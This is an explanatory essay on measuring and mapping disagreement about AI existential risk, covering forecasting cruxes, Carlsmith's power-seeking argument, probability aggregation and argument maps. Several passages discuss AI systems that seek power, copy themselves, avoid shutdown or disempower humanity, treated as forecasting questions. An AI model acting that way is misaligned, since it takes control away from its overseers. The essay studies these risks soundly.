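The averages match the starting forecasts, so both sets of beliefs are consistent. Each crux provides less than a tenth of the information an oracle would, even though one could cut the concerned participant's forecast to a quarter and the other could more than triple the skeptic's. In each case, the answer that would cause such a large shift has only a one-in-five chance, and it would still leave the person unsure about 2100.

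The researchers chose these numbers to match the value of participants' own best questions. The median value of each person's most informative question was 5.29% of an oracle's value in the concerned group and 9.53% among the skeptics. These figures are probably too high, because choosing each person's best question from more than 30 mostly hurried forecasts tends to favor those where a careless answer exaggerated the effect.

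Many individual answers had a value of information (VOI) of zero. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the public data and code for the project, gives the example of a skeptic with the alias Eve, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%. When asked to suppose that at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks before 2030 relied on AI, and that a security breach had killed or injured at least 100 people, she still forecast 3%, so the VOI was zero.

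### Why the camps wanted different questions

The next table gives the median share of an oracle's value for some of the main questions.

| Question | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Will at least three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their risk estimates? | 2.43% | 0% |
| Will two major powers officially be at war with each other for at least a year? | 2.04% | 0% |
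| Will experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment? | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Will an evaluator find dangerous autonomous capabilities? | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Will the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk from AI reach 5%? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Will top superforecasters expect a technology able to cause human extinction to exist by 2100? | 0% | 0.45% |
| Will world economic growth exceed 15% in a year by 2070? | 8.93% | 0.02% |

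Six other questions had no informational value for the median person in either camp. They included whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether Democrats and Republicans would split over AI. Some participants saw no clear link between growth and risk, and others thought 4% was too ordinary to mean much. One pointed out that US growth had been above 4% every year from 1997 to 2000.

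Some questions failed to capture a topic that mattered. Both camps thought it was important whether AI systems would pursue sub-goals such as self-preservation. But a question about whether four peer-reviewed studies would demonstrate this was of no use to the median participant, and one concerned participant said such a demonstration would not be very difficult. Questions about whether such behavior would force a developer to shut down an expensive system, or whether an evaluator would find it in leading models, were more useful.

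The two camps' best questions differed because each camp was unsure about different things. The skeptics doubted whether AI could kill everyone or would seek power, so their best questions were about lethal technologies and about real AI systems grabbing resources or interfering in elections. The concerned participants already took those dangers seriously and were mainly unsure whether anyone would solve alignment in time. Both groups gave a 5% chance of an agreed theoretical solution to alignment by 2030. If one appeared, the median concerned participant's forecast would drop to 2%, while the median skeptic's would not change.

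For each camp, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The answer to such a question reflects surprises that nobody thought to ask about. If the tournament's median superforecaster reached 5%, the median skeptic would go only to 1%.

The concerned participants' answers are odder. If three of the five named researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to 6%, a proportionally much larger cut than the researchers'. Perhaps participants assumed that only a breakthrough could persuade so many experts.

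Polls of trusted peers are still poor guides for research, because they would show that people had changed their minds but not why. Also, nobody would change their mind if everyone waited for their peers to do so first.

The exact rankings deserve little weight. To see how much they depended on chance, the researchers repeatedly drew new groups of 11 from the participants, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all. Among skeptics, the superforecaster question ranked above any given other question in about three-quarters of these samples. The order of the many questions near the bottom was mostly noise.

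### Questions that narrow the gap, and questions that widen it

A question can be informative to both sides without bringing them together. Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much the answer to a crux can be expected to narrow or widen the gap between two people. If their forecasts are *a* and *b*, the researchers measure their disagreement as

*G*(*a*, *b*) = *D*(*a*, *b*) + *D*(*b*, *a*)

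This is what each would gain by adopting the other's view if the other were right. It equals the difference between the two probabilities multiplied by the difference between their log odds, so it reflects the gap in both percentage points and ratios.

The two people usually also disagree about how likely the crux is. The researchers therefore combine their forecasts of the crux by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives a compromise probability *m*. VOD is the present disagreement minus the disagreement expected afterward:

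VOD = *G* now − [*m* × *G* if the crux happens + (1 − *m*) × *G* if it does not]

Learning the answer to a question should narrow the gap if its VOD is positive (a convergent crux) and widen it if its VOD is negative (a divergent crux).

In an ideal convergent crux, two people disagree only about how likely a near-term event is. Suppose Alice gives a 1% chance of extinction and Bob gives 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it did not. Alice puts the chance of such growth at 1% and Bob puts it at 44%. Once they know whether it happened, they will almost agree about the risk of extinction.

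Nothing in the collaboration came close to this. The best shared crux was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can make effective plans for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid shutdown outside a controlled setting. Counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions, this crux would close the most disagreement for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The next best question came first for only seven pairs.

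For the one-hour version, the pair in the middle of the ranking was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present forecast of existential catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Forecast if the evaluator finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Forecast if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that it finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

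With a compromise probability of about 22%, the formula gives an expected fall in disagreement of 5.35%, which the researchers express as a gap shrinking from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives a slightly smaller change, to about 21.7 points. Either way, the best shared crux found in eight weeks should bring this pair only about one point closer.

Blake and Yael would converge only if evaluators found nothing, because Yael would then become less worried. If evaluators did make a frightening discovery, Blake, the skeptic, would barely react, and the gap would grow by almost eight points. Blake's reaction was weaker than most. The median skeptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but gave the discovery only a 1% chance.

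The expected convergence also depends on whose forecast of the crux one believes. Yael can't expect her own forecast to fall on average, for the reason the anonymous skeptic noticed. If her 31.5% is right, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. If Blake's 15% is right, it falls to about 20.9. The one-point convergence therefore comes entirely from assuming that Yael overestimates the chance that these abilities will appear soon. This kind of convergent crux works because it tests a disagreement about the near future.

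Rosenberg and colleagues also combined one camp's forecast of how likely a crux is with the other camp's stated reactions to it. By this measure, the evaluator question rose from eighth to second among the questions most informative to skeptics, and its median value increased more than a hundredfold. So if the concerned camp is right about what evaluators will find, the skeptics will learn far more than they expect. The researchers suggest that such differences are opportunities to bet.

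Participants interpreted the evaluator question differently. Some concerned participants thought that finding these abilities by 2030 would mean dangerous AI was coming sooner. Others found the prospect reassuring because it would mean the tests had worked and caught the problem in time. One participant noted that these two effects could cancel out.

The strongest divergent crux was whether the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The pair in the middle of that ranking was Riley, a concerned participant whose risk estimate was 30%, and Claire, a skeptic at 0.0000001%. Riley gave the event a 20% chance and would fall to 15% if it happened, but rise to 33.8% if it did not. Claire gave it a 1% chance and would not change her estimate either way. Since both thought the event probably wouldn't happen, the likely result is that Riley becomes more worried and Claire doesn't move, leaving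 them about 33.8 points apart. One side can still learn a great deal from a divergent crux. The question about 15% growth would also be expected to widen the gap, but it was more informative to the concerned group than any other question.

### Asking experts for better questions

The best of 250 ideas was worth so little that people may need more help to find good ones. *Conditional Trees* tested a more deliberate method. Its researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewer then asked for an event by 2030, with at least a 10% chance, that would greatly increase that probability. Next, the interviewer asked what event by 2050 would increase the probability again if the first event happened, and what might follow by 2070. The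 resulting chain is a conditional tree. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose idea led to one of the most informative questions.

A separate team turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 forecasting questions, so interviewees did not have to write precise rules themselves. Eight skilled forecasters, all skeptics from the 2023 collaboration, spent about a minute on each question. The researchers then chose a smaller set, and the same forecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of those. For comparison, the researchers used ten questions about AI that had attracted many users on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

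Among questions resolving in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (*p* = .025, meaning a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 40 if the two sets were equally informative). Among later questions, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference could more easily have been chance (*p* = .10).

The top interview question resolving in 2030 asked whether AI systems would stop large numbers of people from using their money, voting, traveling, going online, or getting housing or work. It was worth 3.55% of an oracle on average, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular questions. But one forecaster accounted for most of that average. This person gave the event only a 0.5% chance, but would raise their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which made the question worth about 25% of an oracle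 to them. The average for the other seven was about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues defend keeping such answers because one unusual person in a tiny sample may represent a real minority view. That is reasonable, but it means replacing one forecaster could change the ranking.

The comparison also favored the interview questions because the researchers selected many of them using early ratings, some from the same eight forecasters, while they picked the platform questions mainly for popularity. The result therefore supports the combination of interviews, careful writing and filtering, but it can't show how much the interviews contributed. The filtering was also not very good, since the highest-scoring question, at 6.34%, had failed the one-minute screening and the researchers added it back later. It asked whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 without provoking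 an effective response.

Experts might have judged the popular questions less harshly. Eleven concerned experts rated random selections from the question set, and each question received four to six answers. One popular question, on whether machines would match human intelligence by 2040, scored 4.19% among these experts and 0.14% among the skeptical forecasters. The experts' score for it was higher than their scores for three of the five interview questions for later dates that they saw.

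The experts also rated questions for 2050 and 2070 as much more informative than those for 2030, with an average score of 5.9% compared with 0.63%. Their top question, at 14.7%, was whether there would be no aligned artificial general intelligence by 2070. If those ratings are right, much of the evidence that could change concerned experts' minds would come well after the collaboration's 2030 deadline.

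The method takes a lot of work. It required more than 20 interviews and dozens of carefully written questions, and experts who were happy to be interviewed were much less willing to rate questions afterward. McCaslin and colleagues recommend the full version only for especially important topics. For other topics, they suggest shorter interviews that each produce one or two finished questions, with help from language models or paid volunteers.

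Unlike the collaboration, the study also looked at several surprises at once. Seven of the superforecasters considered every combination of answers to four top questions, about AI shutting people out of ordinary life, cheap pathogens that could cause extinction, the million accidental deaths, and a developer having to shut down an expensive AI after it sought power. If all four happened, their average forecast of extinction would rise 10.7-fold, from 0.94% to about 10%. If none happened, it would fall to about 0.3%. These numbers are fragile because one person's 4.2% accounts for most of the starting average. Still, the results suggest that a run of bad events could move skeptics much closer to the concerned group's view, even though no single question would be expected to do so.

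### Where the cruxes stand in late 2026

One of the 33 quick questions was whether an AI system would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems. The answer already seems to be yes, because AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both the Hilbert and Millennium lists. The rules require a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers to agree that the key pieces of the solution came from prompts to an AI system, and the proof looks likely to qualify.

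In 2023, the median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance and the median skeptic 20%. Neither camp expected it to change their forecasts much. The median concerned forecast was 20% if it happened and about 24% if it did not, and for skeptics the figures were 0.12% and 0.10%. The event has probably now happened, and by these forecasts it should leave the disagreement almost unchanged. That may be right, since a proof is weak evidence about whether people can control AI. But AI's advance in mathematics changed Dwarkesh Patel's mind about superintelligence, so participants who spent ten minutes imagining the event in 2023 may have underestimated how much it would change their views.

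The evaluator crux runs until December 31, 2030, so it cannot resolve "no" before then, and its rules for "yes" are strict. An evaluator must conclude that leading models have all three abilities, in real-world conditions or close simulations of them. The rules also leave a lot to judgment. Each evaluator decides what counts as "effective", a panel settles conflicts between evaluators, and Open Philanthropy researchers or a similar group decide which organizations are similar enough to METR. Worrying results could accumulate for years while the two camps argued about whether the question had resolved.

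Another question was whether an AI system would forecast more accurately in 2030 than the median of a team of ten superforecasters. Scott Alexander's recent verdict on AI forecasters suggests the answer will be yes, but the rules require a contest on 100 standard questions that year. The skeptics' top crux also can't be resolved until 2030, when someone must survey the tournament's superforecasters again.

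Between July 2023 and spring 2024, two of the seven superforecasters in the combinations survey, both skeptics, roughly quadrupled their forecasts of extinction from AI, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The other five did not change theirs. The 4.2% forecast was higher than the lowest forecast among the concerned participants in the collaboration. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether events or thinking through the scenarios had caused these changes. The survey's four questions were all still open, so the changes don't show whether people update as they said they would when a crux resolves.

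The mathematics question offers an early chance to find out. Someone could ask the 22 participants for new forecasts and compare them with those from 2023. The comparison would be rough, because more than three years of other news would also have affected their answers. A cleaner test would be to collect forecasts shortly before a crux is due to resolve and again just afterward.

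## One argument in six premises, put to reviewers and superforecasters

The 2023 collaboration looked for outside events that might change people's minds. Researchers can also locate a disagreement by splitting the case for AI risk into steps and asking for a probability on each. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) did this for one version of the case. Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, cared less about the final number than about helping people disagree productively.

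### The premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

All six premises have a deadline of 2070, and each assumes that the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith's original probabilities are in brackets.

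1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion in damage (65%).
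5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity (40%).
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%, but he did not say which premises had changed. He had never considered the figure stable. Low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, partly depending on his mood.

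"Existential catastrophe" here means a drastic loss in the value of humanity's possible futures. It therefore covers a takeover that leaves many people alive, an outcome that Ryan Greenblatt complained the 2023 collaboration had left out.

### Twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the report and published 12 of the reviews. It used a form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, to ask for rough probabilities on the premises, on the grounds that even rough probabilities are better than words like "plausible". The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares).

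Soares merged some of the premises, so the table compares Thorstad with Daniel Kokotajlo, the most worried reviewer to answer all six.

| Premise | Thorstad | Kokotajlo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 75% | 77% | 1.03 |
| 2. Strong incentives | 20% | 90% | 4.5 |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 0.1% | 75% | 750 |
| 4. $1 trillion in damage | 30% | 90% | 3 |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 0.5% | 95% | 190 |
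| 6. Existential catastrophe | 98% | 98% | 1 |
| Product | 0.00002% | 44% | about 2 million |

Thorstad and Kokotajlo almost agree about when such systems will be possible, so discussing timelines would have done little to narrow their disagreement. They agree exactly about how bad it would be to lose control to these systems. The third and fifth premises account for a factor of about 140,000 in the two-million-fold difference between their estimates. Thorstad wanted a stronger argument that AI systems would seek power, and doubted that they could disempower humanity permanently.

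The estimates for individual premises also showed disagreements that the totals hid. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer at an AI research team both reached a total of about 2%. Wallace gave only a 10% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but a 95% chance that they would do $1 trillion in damage if the first three premises held. The engineer gave 90% and 10% for the same two premises. Wallace suspected that people would not learn to build such systems until they understood AI motivations much better, while the engineer expected early accidents to alert people in time.

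Other reviewers also disagreed about how people would respond to early accidents. Leopold Aschenbrenner thought society could correct its mistakes fairly easily unless AI improved very suddenly or many systems kept up a coordinated deception. He expected competing developers, better cybersecurity and other AI systems to help, and gave the fifth premise a 20% probability. Soares expected governments and companies to respond incompetently. He also thought few systems would be capable enough to do $1 trillion in damage and still weak enough for people to stop.

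Open Philanthropy chose these 12 people, so their answers don't show how common each view is among experts.

### The superforecasters' answers

Open Philanthropy also paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company that grew out of Philip Tetlock's research, to put the premises to superforecasters. Twenty-one of them, including ten the company classed as AI experts, answered alone in September 2022. They then questioned each other's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added forecasts. Everyone could update their forecasts a final time in May 2023. Carlsmith reported the medians in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

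| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |
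| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the last three much lower ones. Multiplying the first four gives a 13.5% chance of $1 trillion in damage by Carlsmith's numbers and 10.4% by the superforecasters' final medians, so they nearly agree on how likely AI systems are to cause an enormous disaster by seeking power. Including the fifth premise lowers Carlsmith's figure to 5.4% and the superforecasters' to 0.5%, so they differ mainly about whether people would regain control after such a disaster.

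They also disagree about the sixth premise, but Carlsmith considered it mostly a question of ethics and saw little reason to defer to forecasters on it. Someone could accept every prediction in the argument and still think a world run by AI might turn out well.

After the discussion, the medians for the first three premises were higher and those for the last three were lower. The discussion may not have caused these changes, because new people had joined and OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the meantime.

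The superforecasters who knew more about AI were not more worried. In the first round, the median overall estimate was about 0.15% among the ten AI experts and 0.35% among the eight others who gave a single number. This is some evidence that the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration were not skeptical just because they were generalists, though these groups are tiny. Some other skilled forecasters gave higher estimates. When Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record, discussed the report, almost every member gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070.

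The estimates also depend on the deadline. The superforecasters gave a 6% chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Like the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration, they seem to expect much of the danger to come later.

Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat. The superforecasters' written arguments had not moved him much, he was unsure how far to trust their record on such distant questions, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was.

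### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

Soares and Kokotajlo worried that splitting the argument into six premises pushed estimates down. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy, and Carlsmith's report describes three ways it can happen.

When people estimate the probability of each premise, they may fail to assume that the earlier premises are true. Suppose an argument has four premises, and a forecaster thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. Each premise has a 90% chance of being true if alignment is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. A forecaster who considers each premise separately gives it 50%, and multiplying the four estimates gives about 6%. But these beliefs imply a 33% chance that all four premises are true, because there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard, and in that case all four hold 66% of the time. The forecaster should have answered 50%,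 82%, 89% and 90%, since each premise that turns out true is evidence that alignment is hard.

People may also be reluctant to give very high probabilities. Someone who never goes above 90% for any premise can't get an overall probability above about 53% from six premises, or 28% from twelve, however strong the argument is.

Finally, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. A developer might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. A system that lacks one of the three APS properties might seek power anyway. Carlsmith accepts that the product of his probabilities is therefore a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two. His argument doesn't cover catastrophes in which people misuse AI that they control.

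To check for the first two problems, Carlsmith regrouped the argument into three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This is a weak test because he already knew the answer from the longer version and had tried to keep his numbers consistent, as he more or less concedes. He also argues that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he wrote that he did not think the solution was to stop breaking claims into parts.

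He also reworded each premise as a statement that things will go well, such as "There won't be strong incentives to build APS systems". This doesn't change the argument's structure, because humanity still avoids this catastrophe if any one of the six statements is true. Soares and another reviewer, the forecaster Eli Lifland, objected to that structure. They would instead list what must go right for humanity to survive. Teshi drew the same contrast in the 2023 collaboration. *A model-based approach to AI existential risk*, which describes a later model based on Carlsmith's, reports that discussants found his version biased toward optimism. They did not want to reverse it, since that would bias it toward pessimism.

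The superforecasters' final median probabilities for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave as their overall estimate. The fallacy could explain this gap, but so could the use of medians, because medians taken from different people need not multiply to the group's median total. In the first round, the product was higher than the overall estimate, at 0.9% compared with 0.3%.

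More than half of the 21 superforecasters gave an overall estimate equal to the product of their probabilities for the six premises, so we can't tell from their answers whether multiplying misled them. Some of the others gave overall estimates far from their product. One person's probabilities multiply to 0.007%, but that person's overall estimate was 5%, about 700 times higher. Another's multiply to 0.4%, and the overall estimate was 15%. Kokotajlo's product is 44%, and his overall estimate was 65%. One superforecaster gave an overall estimate of 12%, lower than the product of 16%.

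So the effect can be huge for a few people, and it is hard to tell which of their two numbers they believe. But it can't explain why Thorstad and Kokotajlo, who filled in the same form, differ by a factor of two million.

### Replacing each number with a range

Alex Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, argued in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022) that single-number estimates hide how unsure people are about each step. Bates wrote the essay for a prize contest. A search of online forums found 11 models of AI risk that gave a probability for every step, and all of them came from Carlsmith or his reviewers.

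Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using a modified version of the premises that assumed AGI would be invented and excluded deliberate misuse. Multiplying their average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe, about a fifth lower than their average direct estimate of 23.2%. For the 14 who called themselves experts, multiplying gave 29.6%, about a quarter lower than their average direct estimate of 39.1%.

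Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a random respondent's answer to each question separately, then multiplied the answers. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more.

The results cluster at the low end because the six answers are multiplied together, so one low answer greatly reduces the product and a high answer can't raise it again. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and the product stays at 1.3% even if the sixth answer is 100%.

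This makes the median much lower than the mean, but it doesn't lower the mean. If a simulation draws its answers independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. Bates's headline figure of 1.6% was the geometric mean of the odds, not the mean or median. That method converts each probability to odds, averages their logarithms and converts the result back, which gives tiny probabilities a great deal of influence.

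An employee of the foundation that ran the contest commented on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the forum version of the essay, that the arithmetic mean of the simulations was 9.65%. (Independent draws alone can't bring 18.7% down to 9.65%, so something else about the data or the model must have differed.) The commenter argued that the arithmetic mean is the one to act on. Suppose your chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. Your overall chance is 25%, so a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, so if you used it you would turn the bet down.

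Bates replied that the choice of average mattered less than the spread. If we might live in either a high-risk or a low-risk world, it makes sense to find out which before planning for a medium risk that exists in neither. People might give up much of AI's economic benefit for safety if the risk is high, but might treat AI more as they now treat natural pandemics if it is low.

That is good advice if researchers can tell the two worlds apart. But the simulated worlds are combinations of survey answers, and half of them are safe mostly because the 42 people surveyed disagreed. As the commenter observed, one can describe a 10% risk as an even chance of a 1% or a 19% risk without learning anything about the danger.

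The simulations also break up people's consistent views by mixing answers from different people, a weakness Bates acknowledges. In the earlier example, the two theories could instead be two people, one who gives all four premises 90% and another who gives them all 10%. Multiplying each person's answers gives 66% and 0.01%, which average 33%. If a simulation picks each answer from either person at random, the mean drops to 6% and the median to 0.8%. Most simulated forecasters then combine the optimist's answers with the pessimist's, although nobody in the survey thinks that way. Because people who worry about one premise tend to worry about the others, the simulations probably make low-risk worlds look too common.

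Bates later changed the model's structure as well. Carlsmith's version doesn't account for whether people solve alignment before or after dangerous systems appear. In Bates's version, a complete solution or an unrelated catastrophe could come before those systems. This structural change, which the form has no question about, reduced the estimated risk by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

### Should anyone give a single number?

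Some critics would go further and stop treating one probability as the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters have no useful comparison to start from, because animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Andrew Lohn argues that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance. He proposes adding two measures, Belief and Plausibility. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side in six has a star, so the Belief is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides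 resemble the visible ones, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. That would fall to 1/6 if the hidden sides turned out to be blank, but someone who hears only "1/3" can't tell that half the die is hidden.

For AI risk, Lohn proposes that experts divide 100% between evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. The probability of catastrophe is then the evidence for it divided by the total evidence, leaving out ignorance. This suggests another way to interpret the gap between the camps in the 2023 collaboration. Both could assign 0.05% to evidence for catastrophe. The skeptics would reach their initial 0.1% by assigning 49.95% to evidence against it, and the concerned would reach their initial 25% by assigning only 0.15%. They would then disagree only about how much evidence there is against catastrophe and how much is unknown.

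Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility, and thinks the camps' comments suggest that they also disagree about the case for catastrophe. The example also shows a weakness in the method, because the concerned expert is 99.8% ignorant yet arrives at a firm-looking 25% from the ratio of two very small amounts of evidence.

Combining several experts' estimates is harder still. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both assign the remainder to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because both have some evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. If both assign the remainder to no catastrophe, one standard rule gives a combined Belief of 4.2% and another gives 3%. Lohn admits that such methods can produce strange results, and that experts may be no better at estimating Belief than probability.

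A wide gap between Belief and Plausibility can also leave a decision unsettled. Suppose a regulator thinks that delaying an AI system is worthwhile only if the risk is above 1%. The concerned expert in Lohn's example has a Belief of 0.05% and a Plausibility of 99.85%, so the higher figure supports a delay and the lower one doesn't. The regulator still has to delay the system or allow it, and so has to act as if the risk were either above or below 1%. The contest employee made a similar point to Bates, that anyone deciding which bets to accept eventually needs a single number.

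The extra figures are more useful when the regulator can wait and learn more. A 25% estimate based on thorough evidence may be hard to improve on, but if the expert admits to knowing almost nothing, the same estimate is a reason to pay for research. Lohn proposes that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability and also ask how strong the evidence is on each side. As of May 2026, Lohn had not seen anyone try this for AI risk.

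## Maps of the whole debate

Carlsmith's six premises follow a single path to catastrophe and leave little room for other paths or for objections to each step. An argument map can include the other paths and the objections as well. People who map the AI debate hope that opponents will find where they actually disagree once they can see the whole debate.

### Claims, links and probabilities

In an argument map, a support link runs from a claim to a conclusion it gives people a reason to accept. An attack link marks a reason to reject something. It can be a rebuttal, which denies the claim itself, or an undercut, which accepts the claim but denies that the conclusion follows from it. *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence*, an online exercise in mapping the AI risk debate, treats a critique by Müller and Cannon as an undercut because they attack the validity of the argument for existential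 risk.

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, whose public views of the risk are about as far apart as any, make a good small example. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, reconstructed their arguments from podcast interviews. Part of the map looks like this, with Yampolskiy's replies placed under LeCun's claims:

- Conclusion (LeCun): people can manage the catastrophic risks of AI.
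  - Support: AI will improve gradually, so developers can add safeguards at each stage.
    - Rebuttal (Yampolskiy): AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves, so no safeguard is sure to last.
  - Support: many groups will build AI, so people can use good systems against rogue ones.
    - Undercut (Yampolskiy): an existential failure leaves no second chance to respond.
  - Support: people have always found countermeasures to new technologies.
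    - Undercut (Yampolskiy): they could recover from those earlier mistakes, but not from this one.

Koçak and colleagues found seven conflicts between the two men. They call three of these "roots", meaning that each would remain if the others were resolved, and trace the other four to the first root, which is about gradual progress. The second and third roots look like a single disagreement, since Yampolskiy gives the same reply to both.

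The map also suggests a disagreement that is missing from the list. LeCun argues that the risk is manageable, while Yampolskiy argues that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Both could be right, just as flying can be safe enough even though no airline can guarantee that its planes will never crash. Part of their dispute may be about how much safety is enough, and evidence about the speed of AI progress would not settle that.

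Adding probabilities turns a map into a model. In a Bayesian network, a common form of such a model, each claim has a probability for every combination of answers to the claims that feed into it. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe depends on only two claims, with these invented numbers:

| Chance of catastrophe | People can recover from failures | They cannot |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves gradually | 1% | 10% |
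| AI improves suddenly | 20% | 60% |

An optimist gives gradual progress and recovery a 95% chance each. If the two claims are independent, the optimist's overall risk is about 2.5%. A pessimist who gives them 30% and 10% gets an overall risk of 42%. The optimist's risk would rise to 16% with only the pessimist's view of speed, and to 11% with only the pessimist's view of recovery. Speed is therefore the better topic for these two to argue about, and they could not have seen this from the diagram alone.

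The example is easy because both people accept the same table. Real opponents may fill it in differently, or deny that these are the two claims that matter. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that experts dispute both the structure of catastrophe scenarios and the numbers in them. The number of probabilities to estimate also doubles with each added question. A claim that depends on two yes-or-no questions needs four probabilities, one that depends on five needs 32, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024.

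### A diagram from 2019

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, presents an influential map without numbers. Its boxes contain questions such as whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent pursuing goals, whether its abilities will arrive in a sudden jump, and whether current machine learning methods can produce it at all. Arrows lead from the answers to possible failures and research strategies. Someone who expects a goal-directed agent has more reason to fear a failure that nobody recognizes in time, and so to want near-proof that the system is safe. Relying on experiments and correcting mistakes along the way makes more sense to someone who expects no sudden jump. Cottier and Shah warned that the arrows show only which ideas favor others, and that readers might reject the reasoning beside them.

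They also left out premises that seemed uncontroversial within the AI safety community, such as the premise that people will deploy AI where a failure could be catastrophic. But many skeptics in the 2023 collaboration doubted that people would let powerful AI spread widely, so they would have wanted to dispute that premise. The diagram mostly covers disagreements among people who are already concerned.

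The comments on the LessWrong copy of the post show how hard such a map is to maintain. When a reader asked about one arrow, the respondent said that a few months had passed and they were no longer certain why it had been drawn, and rejected another arrow because the connection was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget". Other readers said the diagram left out AI timelines, the misuse of AI, and the question of whether AI researchers will be careful without outside pressure. In October 2021 someone rebuilding the diagram as a network with probabilities listed several arrows that seemed to be missing, and asked whether anybody still used it or had a newer version.

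### Modeling Transformative AI Risks

By then a larger team was working on a successor, the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), led by Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded its first year, and some members were volunteers. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* grant list (2021) includes $80,000 for Manheim to study the structure of risks from AI, probably for this project.

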